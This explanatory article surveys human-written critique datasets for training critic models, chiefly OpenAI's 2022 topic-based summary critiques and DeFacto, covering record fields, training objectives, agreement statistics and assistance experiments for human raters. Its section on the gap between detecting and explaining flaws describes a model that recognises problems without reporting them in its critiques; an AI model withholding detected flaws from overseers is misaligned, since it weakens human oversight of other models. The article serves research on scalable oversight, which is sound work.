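# Human-Written Critique Datasets for Training Critic Models

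## What a critique dataset contains and how a critic learns from it

A critic model is a language model that reads a piece of work, such as a summary, a program or an answer to a question, and describes what is wrong with it. Developers can prompt a general-purpose model to do this or train a model on examples, the most direct of which are critiques written by people. A critique dataset pairs each piece of work with the flaws somebody found in it. Some research groups pay annotators to write the critiques, and others gather existing comments, such as programmers' reviews of each other's code.

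Developers want critics largely because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or choose between them, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters overlook a kind of flaw, nothing in this process discourages it.

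Raters miss many flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked labelers at OpenAI to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, then had other labelers criticise them. The second group found the intended flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with a model's critiques. Programmers do not seem to do better. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that paid reviewers, who took around fifty minutes per program, caught fewer inserted bugs than language models did. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. All these errors were planted, and some were deliberately subtle, so the rates may not apply to ordinary mistakes.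 But ordinary mistakes can also be hard to spot, because the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a wrong answer can have.

### The parts of a record

A critique record needs at least a question (often with a source text), an answer and a critique. Many datasets add a severity rating, an error type, a quoted span showing where the flaw is, or a refinement, which is an answer rewritten to address the critique. The dataset that Saunders and colleagues built from summaries of stories and articles also has two yes-or-no labels. Critiqueability records whether the answer has any flaw that someone could point out, and helpfulness records whether a critique names a real shortcoming. Here is one of their records, with the longer texts condensed.

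| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source text | A story about a quiet king who gives no orders and does every job himself. It ends: "Thank you king Steve. Minecraft Steve." |
| Question | "Summarize the story's setting." |
| Answer | The setting is a medieval kingdom, with the king as main character. He is good and active. The narrator, a child, has always wondered why he is so unlike other people. |
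| Critiqueability | Yes |
| Critique | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." |
| Helpfulness | Yes |
| Refinement | "The story is set in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft." The remaining content stays the same. |

This example has no severity, type or span, though Saunders and colleagues collected all three for parts of their data. Their severity levels were minor, medium, major and critical, each meant to be about twice as bad as the one before. Their error types were coverage (the summary leaves out something relevant), accuracy, coherence and "other". The missing video game would presumably count as a coverage flaw. For coverage flaws, labelers who marked spans had to highlight the source text, since an omission has no location in the answer. The critiques in McAleese and colleagues' work on code attach each comment to a quotation from the answer, which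 suits code because a bug can usually be traced to a specific line.

Datasets also differ in what they count as one critique. Saunders and colleagues told labelers to limit each critique to a single issue, but in McAleese and colleagues' data, one critique of a program can contain several comments. A dataset with twice as many critiques as another therefore does not necessarily describe twice as many flaws.

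### Critiques compared with scores, preferences and labels

Suppose the annotator had given the King Steve summary only a score of 5 out of 7. A model trained on many such scores could learn to predict how satisfied readers will be, which is useful for ranking answers, but the score contains no information about Minecraft.

A preference between two summaries contains even less information. Saunders and colleagues note that people typically spend several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit. Preferences work well for training a reward model but poorly for teaching a model to explain its verdict. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. Because there are only two possible picks, the model can choose correctly even when its critique is worthless, and training that rewards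 correct picks will reinforce the worthless critique too.

An error label alone gives only a rough indication of what is wrong. From the label "coverage", a classifier can learn to recognise summaries that leave something out, without learning to identify what is missing. A written critique specifies the omission. Critiques can also be converted into simpler labels, though the labels can't be converted back into critiques. For example, Saunders and colleagues counted an answer as critiqueable if and only if the labeler had written a critique of it.

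The refinement comes closer to matching the critique as training data, because it also contains the missing fact. But a model that sees only the old and new answers has to infer the reason for the change. Some recent evidence suggests that stating the reason helps. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reports experiments in which an expert model reviewed a weaker agent's steps, and researchers trained the agent on either corrected actions alone or corrected actions with written critiques. Adding the critiques gave better results in every setting tested. Because the expert was a model and the goal was to improve the agent's actions, the result supports the value of written critiques but doesn't show how much human authorship adds.

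### The training objective

The standard way to learn from these records is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the further training of an already trained language model to reproduce human examples. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Write q for the question and source text, a for the answer, and c₁, …, c_T for the tokens of the human critique. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this sum as large as possible over the dataset:

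log p(c | q, a; θ) = Σₜ log p(cₜ | q, a, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁; θ), for t = 1 to T

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) states the same objective compactly as the expected value of log p(c | x, ŷ), where x is the input and ŷ is the model's attempt at it.

The loss sums over only the critique's tokens. Saunders and colleagues mask everything except the human demonstration, so the model receives the passage, question and answer as context but isn't trained to produce them. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to write the flawed answer. Some designs train on both the answer and the critique. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains on full sequences of reasoning steps and model-written critiques, because its goal is a single model that solves problems and checks itself along the way.

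An example with invented numbers shows which word a critic has most to learn from. Treat each word of the King Steve critique as one token, and suppose an untrained critic gives "video" a probability of 0.01 and each of the other ten words 0.9. The log-probabilities sum to about −5.66, and "video" accounts for −4.61 of that. The stock opening, "The answer should mention", is easy to learn, but the word that identifies the flaw is harder because a model can only predict it reliably by connecting the story's last line with the answer's failure to mention it.

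A model trained only on critiques of flawed answers would criticise flawless ones too. Saunders and colleagues therefore put the critiqueability label just before the critique in the training text. After reading an answer, the model first predicts "Yes" or "No", and P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) is a score for deciding whether to ask for a critique. If "Yes" is already filled in, the model will critique even a perfect answer.

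### When one answer has many valid critiques

The objective treats the human critique as the right output, but for most answers it is only one of several valid critiques. In the King Steve example, an annotator could fairly have objected instead that two of the answer's three sentences describe characters, though the question asked about the setting. In another example from Saunders and colleagues, their model wrote eight critiques of a summary of measures against the coronavirus, and the labeler marked six as helpful. Several of the six were differently worded objections to padding, and one corrected a claim about a Navy ship's purpose.

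Imitation is a poor way to train a critic when an answer has several valid critiques. Probabilities sum to one, so each training step that makes the recorded critique more likely makes the alternatives, including valid ones, less likely as a group. If an answer has three flaws and annotators write up one of them at random, even a model that can identify all three can do no better than give each a probability of one third. In practice, annotators write about what they notice, so a critic that learns their habits will most readily name the flaw people spot most often, which may not be the worst one. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuned model is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written, which is a serious limitation for a tool meant to find what people miss.

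When a labeler misses the only flaw in an answer, they also mark the answer "not critiqueable", and the model learns to pass such answers. Unassisted labelers often missed the planted flaws, so some of these labels must be wrong. Saunders and colleagues reduced the problem by asking for a series of critiques per answer, roughly from most to least important, but each series still covers only the flaws that one labeler noticed.

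The same difficulty makes automatic tests unreliable when they compare a critic's output with a single human reference. *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from code review. The human reviewer asked whether a function call would slow the program down. A model questioned the condition being checked, which was also a fair point. The model's comment scored 0.0458 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

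Li and colleagues tested plain imitation by fine-tuning two open models on 12,000 examples with human critiques from HelpSteer3, a large feedback dataset. They then measured how often each model picked the better answer on seven benchmarks. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell slightly from an average of 62.9 to 61.4, while Gemma3-12B rose from 63.1 to 65.2. On the same 12,000 examples, a method that rewarded the models for correct picks and for reasons consistent with the human ones reached 65.9 and 66.6. Li and colleagues' own method, which turns the human critiques into checklists of points that a good critique should cover, reached 69.2 and 70.3, but it also used another 48,000 examples that had only preference labels. Because these averages measure how well the models pick answers, they are weak evidence about whether imitation improved the models' critiques. They do suggest that human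 critiques contain useful information that imitation misses. Akyürek and colleagues had drawn a similar lesson earlier. They used imitation as a first stage, then rewarded their critic when its critiques led another model to a better revision.

### Precision and recall

If matching a reference is a poor test, one can measure a critique's precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of the critique's points that are correct, and recall is the share of the answer's flaws that the critique names. For example, if an answer has five flaws and a critique makes four points, of which three are correct and name different flaws, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is about 0.67.

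A judge can measure a critique's precision by checking each point, but measuring its recall requires a full list of the answer's flaws, which nobody has for an ordinary answer. One workaround is to plant a flaw and see whether the critic finds it, though this measures recall only for the planted flaw. Another is to have a strong model write a thorough reference critique. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *The Critique of Critique*, splitting critiques into the smallest statements that make sense on their own. Human-written critiques scored 83% on precision and 61% on recall, and contained 3.3 such statements on average, compared with 7.0 in GPT-4's references. People seem to write short critiques that are mostly right. But GPT-4 both wrote the references and did the scoring, so the 61% is the share of GPT-4's remarks that the humans also made, and some of those remarks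 may not have been worth making.

Li and colleagues' checklists lead to slightly different definitions of precision and recall. If a critique matches m points on the list, misses u and gets e wrong, its precision is m / (m + e) and its recall is m / (m + u + e). Neither number changes if the critic invents a flaw about something not on the list, so this measure of precision is less strict than the ordinary one.

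The two measures trade off against each other. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques cover more of the real problems but also contain more nitpicks and more hallucinated flaws, which do not exist. Because a nitpick is true, it counts toward precision unless the judge has instructions to discount it.

### Agreement between annotators

All these measurements depend at some point on human judgments, and people disagree for reasons ranging from carelessness to sincere differences in standards. The simplest check is percentage agreement. For example, two annotators each decide whether the same 100 answers contain a flaw, and we count how often they reach the same verdict.

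| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A passes | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 answers, or 70%. Some of that would happen by luck. If A flagged 60% of answers and B flagged 50% without reading any of them, both would flag 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% and both would pass 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, for a chance agreement of 50%. Cohen's kappa expresses how far the annotators got beyond chance, as a fraction of how far they could have got:

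κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when flaws are rare. If two annotators each flag five answers out of 100 and never the same one, they agree on 90% of the answers, yet kappa is slightly below zero.

Published agreement between annotators varies with the task. Naik and colleagues report a kappa of 0.804 between two of their own authors, who used a written codebook to judge whether statements about code changes were correct. Saunders and colleagues' labelers agreed about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.5 if chance agreement was 50%.

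Both measures compare only the verdicts, not the critiques that explain them. If A flags the King Steve summary for omitting Minecraft and B flags it for digressing about the characters, they count as agreeing in the table above.

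## OpenAI's critiques of topic-based summaries, 2022

Saunders and colleagues released their dataset in June 2022. The work was motivated by tasks much harder than summarising, such as finding every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, which people struggle to do. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), described critiques of summaries as a proof of concept for helping people with such tasks. The models were of GPT-3's generation and much weaker than current ones, so the test results are mainly of historical interest, though they are still informative about what a model does and doesn't learn from human critiques.

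### Three rounds of collection

The labelers were hourly contractors for OpenAI, all fluent in English and most of them native speakers. In the first round they read a passage (a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web page, usually news), wrote one to eight questions about it, and answered each with a summary of up to a paragraph. Each question had to require more than a keyword search to answer. Labelers typically also included one question about a topic the passage didn't cover, for which the right answer was empty. This round produced more than 6,000 questions with summaries, on more than 2,000 passages. Saunders and colleagues used them to train a model to write summaries.

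The second round collected critiques of that model's summaries. A labeler saw several summaries for each question, rated each from 1 to 7, ranked them, and then wrote critiques of each one. Each critique had to name a specific issue, so "This answer could be better" was not acceptable. Labelers marked every critique with a severity, from minor to critical, and, for part of the project, an error type such as coverage or accuracy.

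When labelers wrote refinements, they wrote one for each critique, and each refinement built on the one before. If a summary had three flaws, the first refinement fixed one, the next fixed another, and the last was supposed to have no flaws left. As a result, about half of the refinement examples start from text that a person had already partly rewritten. Labelers marked some summaries as too poor to fix without a complete rewrite.

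Saunders and colleagues then trained a model on everything collected so far and had it write 8 to 16 critiques for each summary in a new set. In the third round, labelers marked each critique as helpful or not. If none was helpful, they said whether a helpful critique existed. If some were, they could add a better one that made a substantially different point. They also ranked the helpful critiques, but Saunders and colleagues never used the rankings.

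The table shows the number of training examples of each main type. The last column covers the question-answering and general summarising tasks the project started with.

| Type of example | Topic-based summaries | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 6,235 | 43,285 |
| Critiqueability labels | 31,279 | 55,042 |
| Critiques | 15,277 | 19,194 |
| Refinements | 14,323 | 19,194 |
| Helpfulness labels | 41,724 | 0 |

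More than half of the human critiques (19,194 of 34,471) concern tasks for which Saunders and colleagues report no results. They kept this older data in the training set but tested only on topic-based summaries and a few artificial problems. For summaries, the largest group of data is the helpfulness labels, all given to model-written critiques, presumably because labeling a critique takes less time than writing one.

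Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on all these tasks, including writing the summaries. They wanted the critic to be exactly as capable as the summariser, so that it could detect any mistake the summariser could in some sense detect. They repeated the training with five pretrained models of different capability to see how the results changed with scale.

### How a missing critique became "no flaw"

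In the second round, Saunders and colleagues inferred whether a summary was flawless instead of asking the labelers directly. The labeling tool required at least one critique for any rating below 7, so a summary without critiques was one its labeler had rated perfect. The researchers labeled these summaries and the last refinement in each series "not critiqueable", and the earlier refinements "critiqueable".

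This rule assumes that if a careful reader finds no flaws, there are none. Saunders and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption often fails. In a later experiment, some labelers looked for flaws in model-written summaries unaided, while others had a list of model-written critiques. The unaided labelers wrote at least one critique for 54% of the summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 78% and 4.9 for labelers who had the list.

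If every summary that assisted labelers criticised was flawed, at least 78% of the summaries had flaws. Unaided labelers passed 46% of the summaries, and more than half of those (at least 24% of the total) must then have been flawed. The share of passes that were wrong is probably lower in the training data, because the experiment used longer passages, which make flaws easier to miss, and some of the extra critiques were trivial or mistaken.

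In two of the published samples, an unaided labeler rated a summary 7 out of 7, but an assisted labeler criticized it. The first summary, written by a person, placed two co-workers at a "court", and the assisted labeler pointed out that the men worked at a golf course. The unaided labeler had missed the error. The second summary described asynchronous programming in one sentence, as one of Python's methods for running several tasks at once, and the assisted labeler called the lack of further explanation a major flaw. In this case, the two labelers may have wanted different amounts of detail. The critiqueability label doesn't distinguish missed errors from differences in preference.

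The ratings also contain errors. According to the summary in another sample, soldiers had taken a girl's mother, but they had taken her father. The assisted labeler identified the mistake and marked it critical, but still rated the summary 7 out of 7.

Missed flaws also complicate comparisons between models. Labelers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and more than 30% of the strongest models'. Stronger models presumably write more summaries without flaws, but their remaining flaws may also be harder to see, and the label doesn't separate the two effects.

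### The assistance experiment

The 54% and 78% figures come from the main experiment, which had six conditions. Each question had three summaries: one from the model, one by a labeler who answered honestly, and one in which the same labeler planted a flaw that was hard to spot. Each summary went to one unaided labeler and one assisted labeler, so six people worked on each question. None of them had seen the passage before, and they had no time limit.

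Saunders and colleagues showed assisted labelers eight model-generated critiques, minus any duplicates. They generated the critiques at different settings of temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is, and sorted them by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness. Labelers could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

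Assisted labelers submitted about 50% more critiques than unassisted labelers. Most of the additional critiques were minor and concerned coverage, but the number of major and critical critiques also rose. In an earlier trial, unassisted labelers averaged 0.74 critiques per summary in 6.27 minutes, and labelers with eight suggestions averaged 1.31 in 6.26 minutes. Labelers with four suggestions averaged 1.06.

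Assisted labelers adopted about as many critiques from the model as unaided labelers wrote in total. If assisted labelers submitted 50% more critiques overall, they wrote only about half as many of their own as they would have alone. The model may have already made some of the points they would have made, or they may have searched less carefully once they had a list. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but less careful searching would be a problem if the model's critiques systematically missed certain flaws.

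A larger number of critiques could also mean that people were accepting bad suggestions. The misleading summaries provide a check, because their writers recorded the flaw they had planted, then judged whether the other labelers had found it and whether each of those labelers' critiques was valid. The ranges in the table are one standard error on each side.

| Misleading summaries | With model critiques | Without |
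|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 45% ± 5 | 27% ± 5 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 71% | 73% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
| Valid critiques that were also novel | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |

Assistance helped people find the intended flaw. The 18-point improvement is about two and a half times its standard error, if the two groups are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be chance. It is uncertain whether assistance also helped people find valid flaws that the writer hadn't thought of, because the difference in these novel critiques is smaller than its standard error.

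The validity rates with and without assistance were nearly equal, at 71% and 73%, so the proportion of invalid critiques barely changed. The figures imply that their number still rose, from roughly 0.2 per summary without assistance to 0.4 with it. The people who had written the summaries judged more than a quarter of the unaided critiques invalid. The critic was trained on critiques from the same pool of labelers, so a fair number of its training examples may also be invalid by the same standard.

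A model trained to imitate these labelers could still show them flaws they had missed, because each labeler overlooks different things on different days and the model learned from all of them. It also offered eight suggestions, while an unaided labeler often stopped at one or none. Saunders and colleagues describe the effect as making the labelers more careful, which is a more modest claim than saying the critic could find flaws that people can't.

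An independent comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, had the same title as the announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*. Its author, who had previously worked with the team, considered the misleading summaries the cleanest test in the paper and found the comparison of time spent less satisfying. The author concluded that the critiques helped only a little, which was a promising sign but not yet convincing evidence that the approach would work in practice.

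Finding more flaws is useful mainly if it leads to better verdicts, and the evidence for that was weaker. Before settling on the experiment above, Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to choose the better of two summaries, with or without critiques. They took the combined judgment of five unaided people as the right answer. Human-written critiques made individual labelers significantly more accurate. Model-written critiques gave a small improvement that was within the noise, and the team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labeling.

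OpenAI also tried adding quotations from the passage and the summary to support each critique. The quotations did not help labelers find more flaws, but they saved labelers a little under a minute. Highlighting the longest stretch of text that a critique shared with the passage or summary saved almost as much time and requires no trained model.

### The critic compared with people

Saunders and colleagues asked labelers which critiques were helpful, comparing those written by people, by their best fine-tuned model, and by a model trained in the style of InstructGPT to follow general instructions. Labelers found the fine-tuned model's critiques helpful more often than the InstructGPT-style model's, but substantially less often than the human ones. The InstructGPT-style model still did surprisingly well, given that it had no training in writing critiques.

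OpenAI ran this comparison only on summaries in which a person had found a flaw. This favours people somewhat, because it leaves out summaries whose flaws only a model had noticed. But the failed attempt to improve comparisons supports the same conclusion, since human critiques made a measurable difference there and model critiques did not.

The published samples show some of the critic's weaknesses. For a summary of a speech on human rights, it produced five critiques, all about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals". Labelers marked three as helpful. The other two gave the wrong correction, adding an "l" or an "a". In another sample, five of the eight critiques were about the summary not naming a woman's children. Another was about the omission of her father's opposition to her marriage. The model gave that critique a helpfulness score of 0.83, but the labeler rejected it.

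These samples also show that the helpfulness labels are noisy. One summary of a story about a world with an eighth day of the week left out some characters called the Transitioners. The critique "The answer could mention the Transitioners" was labeled helpful, but the nearly identical "The answer should mention the Transitioners" was labeled not helpful, which gives a model no sensible distinction to learn.

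Larger models wrote better critiques. Their critiques of their own summaries were helpful more often than smaller models' were, even though the larger models' summaries were harder to criticise. The training critiques were mostly of summaries from relatively capable models, which could have given the larger models an advantage, but Saunders and colleagues thought this effect was minimal. They also saw less consistent improvement on artificial tasks such as addition, and warned against assuming that critics always get better with scale.

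Refinement gave a second measure of critique quality, since a model that sees a good critique should improve its summary more than one that merely tries again. The benefit of a single critique was unclear, but critiques did help when the model wrote several and revised its summary using the one with the highest helpfulness score. However, writing several revisions without critiques and choosing the best worked at least as well for a similar amount of computation. The improved summaries won about 60% of comparisons with the originals, a margin too small to be decisive according to the Alignment Forum post.

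### Detecting flaws and explaining them

A model may correctly predict that a summary is flawed without being able to explain the flaw, which limits how useful it is to people relying on it as a critic. To find out how often this happens, Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to generate summaries (G), discriminate between good and bad ones (D), and critique them (C). The difference between D and C, which they call the CD gap, is the part of the model's ability to recognise flaws that doesn't show up in its critiques.

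Discriminating produces a score and critiquing produces text, so the two need a common scale. Saunders and colleagues used both to choose between summaries and then compared the quality of the choices:

1. The model writes two summaries in answer to the same question.
2. To measure D, they keep the summary that the model considers less likely to have a flaw, using its critiqueability score.
3. To measure C, the model writes one critique of each summary. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and they keep the summary with the less serious problem.
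4. For G, they take a summary without selecting.
5. Labelers judge the quality of the summaries chosen in each way.

The CD gap is the quality of the summaries chosen in step 2 minus the quality of those chosen in step 3. Suppose the soldiers take the girl's father, but one of two summaries has them taking her mother. A model might give the wrong summary the higher probability of a flaw, so D picks the right one. But if the model's critique of the wrong summary mentions only a minor omission, and its critique of the right one mentions a more serious omission, C picks the wrong one. In this case, the model detected a problem with the wrong summary but didn't describe it in the critique.

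One of their measures of quality was how often the chosen summary beats one drawn at random from the same pair. Choosing at random gives 50%. Even perfect selection gives only 75%, because half the time the random draw is the chosen summary itself, which counts as a tie:

½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

For N summaries, the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2N). With two summaries, all differences between G, C and D must therefore fit within 25 percentage points, which makes small trends hard to detect.

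On topic-based summaries, choosing a summary by the model's ability to recognise flaws (D) worked better than choosing by its written critiques (C), and both worked better than taking a summary without selection. Larger models were better at both recognising flawed summaries and writing critiques, but the gap between D and C stayed roughly the same size across the five models.

Saunders and colleagues did not establish why. They suggest, among other things, that a discriminator can use clues that would not help in a critique. For example, it might predict a flaw because it recognises the writing style of a labeler whose answers tend to contain flaws, without identifying any particular flaw. A larger model would presumably be better both at using such clues and at writing critiques. The training method may also contribute, because imitating human critiques doesn't directly reward a model for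 explaining whatever led it to predict a flaw, so there is no obvious reason for the gap to close as models grow.

The measurement of the gap between C and D has biases in both directions. A person checks the critiques in step 3, which gives C some help that D doesn't get and may make the gap look smaller than it is. The model also gets only one attempt at each critique, which may make the gap look larger. When people saw eight critiques per summary instead of one, C improved but still seemed to fall short of D. A more basic problem is that labelers supply both the labels that train the discriminator and the final judgments of quality. If they consistently overlook certain flaws, a discriminator can do well by predicting what labelers notice, and part of its advantage over the critic then comes from predicting labelers better.

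Pairs of honest and misleading summaries avoid some of that difficulty, because their writers knew which was which. Saunders and colleagues tested whether the model could pick the honest summary using either its critiqueability scores or the helpfulness score of its best critique of each summary. The second method improved when the model generated more critiques to choose from, but appeared to level off below the first. This is evidence of a gap, although helpfulness scores may be higher for nitpicks than for serious flaws.

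The gap was positive for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. It was negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions, where critiques led to better choices than the model's own scores did. A program checked the critiques perfectly in these tasks, which probably helped the critique-based choices. The results don't support a general claim that models recognise more flaws than they can explain, or that the gap persists at every scale. OpenAI still called reducing the gap an important priority, because a model that leaves out problems it has detected would supervise other models poorly.

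### Agreement and the choice of task

The project assumed that judging a critique is easier than judging the work it criticises. If a critique says that the soldiers took the father, a labeler only has to check one fact in the passage, whereas judging the whole summary means looking for every possible error. Labelers agreed about 75% of the time both when comparing two critiques and when comparing two summaries, although one would expect more agreement on critiques if they were easier to judge.

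This doesn't refute the idea, because two critiques may be equally good, and people can disagree about which is better while fully agreeing that both are correct. But it does suggest that the critiques weren't making people's judgments much more consistent. Saunders and colleagues add the more awkward possibility that a misleading critique of a good summary looks just like a good critique of a poor one. Without an independent record of the flaws, the only standard available is the labelers' opinion, which the critic is supposed to improve.

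Their choice of task made this harder to resolve. Labelers needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, so assistance could save little time, and success on such an easy task might not carry over to harder ones. There is also no definitive list of a summary's errors, and readers differ over how much detail to expect. Saunders and colleagues noted that where people's preferences really differ, every answer may be open to criticism. They suggested moving to harder tasks with more objective answers, such as programming and mathematics.

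Another limitation is that Saunders and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, although reinforcement learning had considerably improved models trained on similar tasks. They also acknowledge that few others could repeat the project because it required large models, a great deal of human labeling and several rounds of training. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train critics of code rather than summaries. McAleese and colleagues found that, for programs with naturally occurring errors, people preferred these models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

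### Later uses of the data

Saunders and colleagues published the answers, critiques and helpfulness labels used for their final models, along with the results of the assistance experiment. Other researchers could therefore train critics without paying for new annotations, and at least two groups did so in 2023.

Akyürek and colleagues trained a small critic, with 770 million parameters, on 14,230 of the critiques. GPT-3, which was more than 200 times larger, then used the critic's output to revise the summaries. They compared the revised summaries with human-written ones using several measures of similarity. The table below shows two of these measures. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording, and BLEURT is a trained model's estimate of similarity in meaning. As a baseline, they gave GPT-3 the same instruction every time, "Improve the answer."

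| What GPT-3 received | ROUGE-L | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the answer." | 50.9 | 0.09 |
| Critiques from a critic trained by imitation | 50.7 | 0.06 |
| Critiques from the same critic after reinforcement learning | 52.6 | 0.10 |
| Human critiques from the dataset | 55.8 | 0.22 |

The human critiques helped GPT-3, but a critic trained to imitate them was no better than the fixed instruction. Reinforcement learning closed a little over a third of the gap between that critic and the human critiques on ROUGE-L, and a quarter of it on BLEURT. The ROUGE-L figure probably overstates the improvement, because the critic's reward was an average of ROUGE scores. The critic was also very small, so a larger one might have learned more from the same data.

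The dataset's error locations, categories and severity ratings proved useful even without the text of the critiques. In *LLMRefine*, Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) trained a version of Google's PaLM model on 17,872 annotated summaries to list each error's location, type and severity. A second model used the list to revise the summary, and the process repeated up to ten times. The system kept any revision that scored better. It also kept some that scored worse, with a probability that fell over time, so that it could try different wordings early on without ending up with a poor one. Xu and colleagues report gains of up to 2.2 points on ROUGE-L for topic-based summaries. Saunders and colleagues had designed the dataset for human readers of critiques, but in both this system and Akyürek and colleagues' revisions, the feedback went straight to another model.

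## Small paid datasets with typed errors: DeFacto and Shepherd

OpenAI's labelers could criticise a summary for anything, including a lack of detail, so it was hard to separate missed errors from differences in taste. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) asked only whether the source article supported everything in the summary. Their dataset, DeFacto, contains 2,561 summaries of news articles. A paid annotator checked each summary against its article and corrected it if necessary.

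The summaries came from PEGASUS, a summarisation model, and the articles from XSum, a standard collection of news stories with reference summaries. An earlier study that Liu and colleagues cite found that about 77% of XSum's reference summaries contain something the article doesn't support, and a model trained on such references also learns to add unsupported details. Annotators found at least one factual error in 71.1% of the PEGASUS summaries.

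### What the annotators supplied

The annotator first decided whether the summary was consistent with the article. If it wasn't, they classed its errors as intrinsic (the summary misinterprets the article), extrinsic (it adds information the article doesn't contain) or both. They then explained their verdict in their own words and picked a sentence from the article as evidence. For a faulty summary, they also wrote instructions for fixing it and made the fix themselves, changing as little as possible. The instructions followed templates for removing, adding, replacing or modifying information, or for rewriting the whole summary. Here is one record, with the explanation and instructions condensed.

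| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | "A Wirral biscuit factory is to close with the loss of 342 jobs." |
| Explanation | The factory is in Moreton, not Wirral, and 342 affected families are not the same as 342 lost jobs. |
| Instructions | Replace Wirral with Moreton. Replace the loss of 342 jobs with the effect on 342 families. |
| Edited summary | "A Moreton biscuit factory is to close, affecting 342 families." |

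Moreton is on the Wirral peninsula, so the original location was presumably right. But under Liu and colleagues' definition, a true detail is still an error if the article doesn't support it. In another record, the annotator removed two men's first names from a football story for the same reason. A critic trained on DeFacto will therefore flag details that many readers would accept.

Liu and colleagues recruited annotators in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Relatively few candidates passed the qualification test. Annotators earned $1.20 to $2.00 per summary, based on a rate of $12 an hour, which implies six to ten minutes of work. Most summaries had one annotator, but 100 had three, which made it possible to measure agreement.

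Agreement between DeFacto's annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.53 for whether a summary had any error and 0.56 for whether it had an extrinsic one, but only 0.19 for intrinsic errors. The labels for intrinsic errors are thus less dependable than the verdicts on whether a summary has any error. The two types may be hard to tell apart. If a summary names the wrong town, one annotator can reasonably call it a misreading (intrinsic) and another an invention (extrinsic). Annotators also chose matching evidence sentences only 44% of the time.

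### Writing instructions compared with following them

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one model to write the feedback and another to apply it. Both started from T0pp, which has 11 billion parameters, and were trained on the 701 faulty summaries in the training set. The editing model received the article, the summary and an annotator's instructions. Human judges checked 100 of its revisions and found that 97% were more consistent with the article than the original summaries were, and that 91% followed the instructions.

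Writing the instructions was much harder. Judges rated 39% of the critic's instructions as useful for correcting the errors and another 31% as partly useful. They rated fewer as equivalent to the annotator's own (24% fully and 45% partly) because an editor can often fix an error in more than one way, such as by deleting or replacing a wrong name.

The next table compares the editing model's results when it received instructions from different sources. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the annotator's edited summary. DAE and QAFactEval automatically estimate how well the article supports the summary. The unedited summaries scored 0.704 on DAE and 1.84 on QAFactEval.

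| Instructions given to the editing model | ROUGE-1 | DAE | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 0.835 | 2.25 |
| From the trained critic | 75.1 | 0.859 | 2.30 |
| From GPT-4, without fine-tuning | 63.6 | 0.860 | 2.60 |
| From the annotators | 88.7 | 0.904 | 2.47 |

The trained critic closed about a third of the gap between using no instructions and using human-written ones on DAE, and about a fifth on QAFactEval. Human-written instructions have an unfair advantage on ROUGE-1 because the same person wrote both the instructions and the reference summary.

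GPT-4 was not trained on DeFacto, yet it equalled the trained critic on DAE and clearly beat it on QAFactEval. Liu and colleagues counted its low ROUGE-1 score against it, because they wanted minimal edits and GPT-4's instructions led to larger ones. GPT-3.5 replied that 23.9% of the summaries needed no editing, although it had been told in the prompt that they were faulty. GPT-4 made this mistake for 1.8%.

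Word overlap was a poor measure of the critic's quality. The critic's instructions had a ROUGE-1 score of 52.6 against the annotators' instructions, while the annotators' scored 51.0 against each other. By that measure the critic was as good as a person, but judges found fewer than half of its instructions fully useful. The templates probably account for much of the overlap, because any two instructions to replace something will share most of their words.

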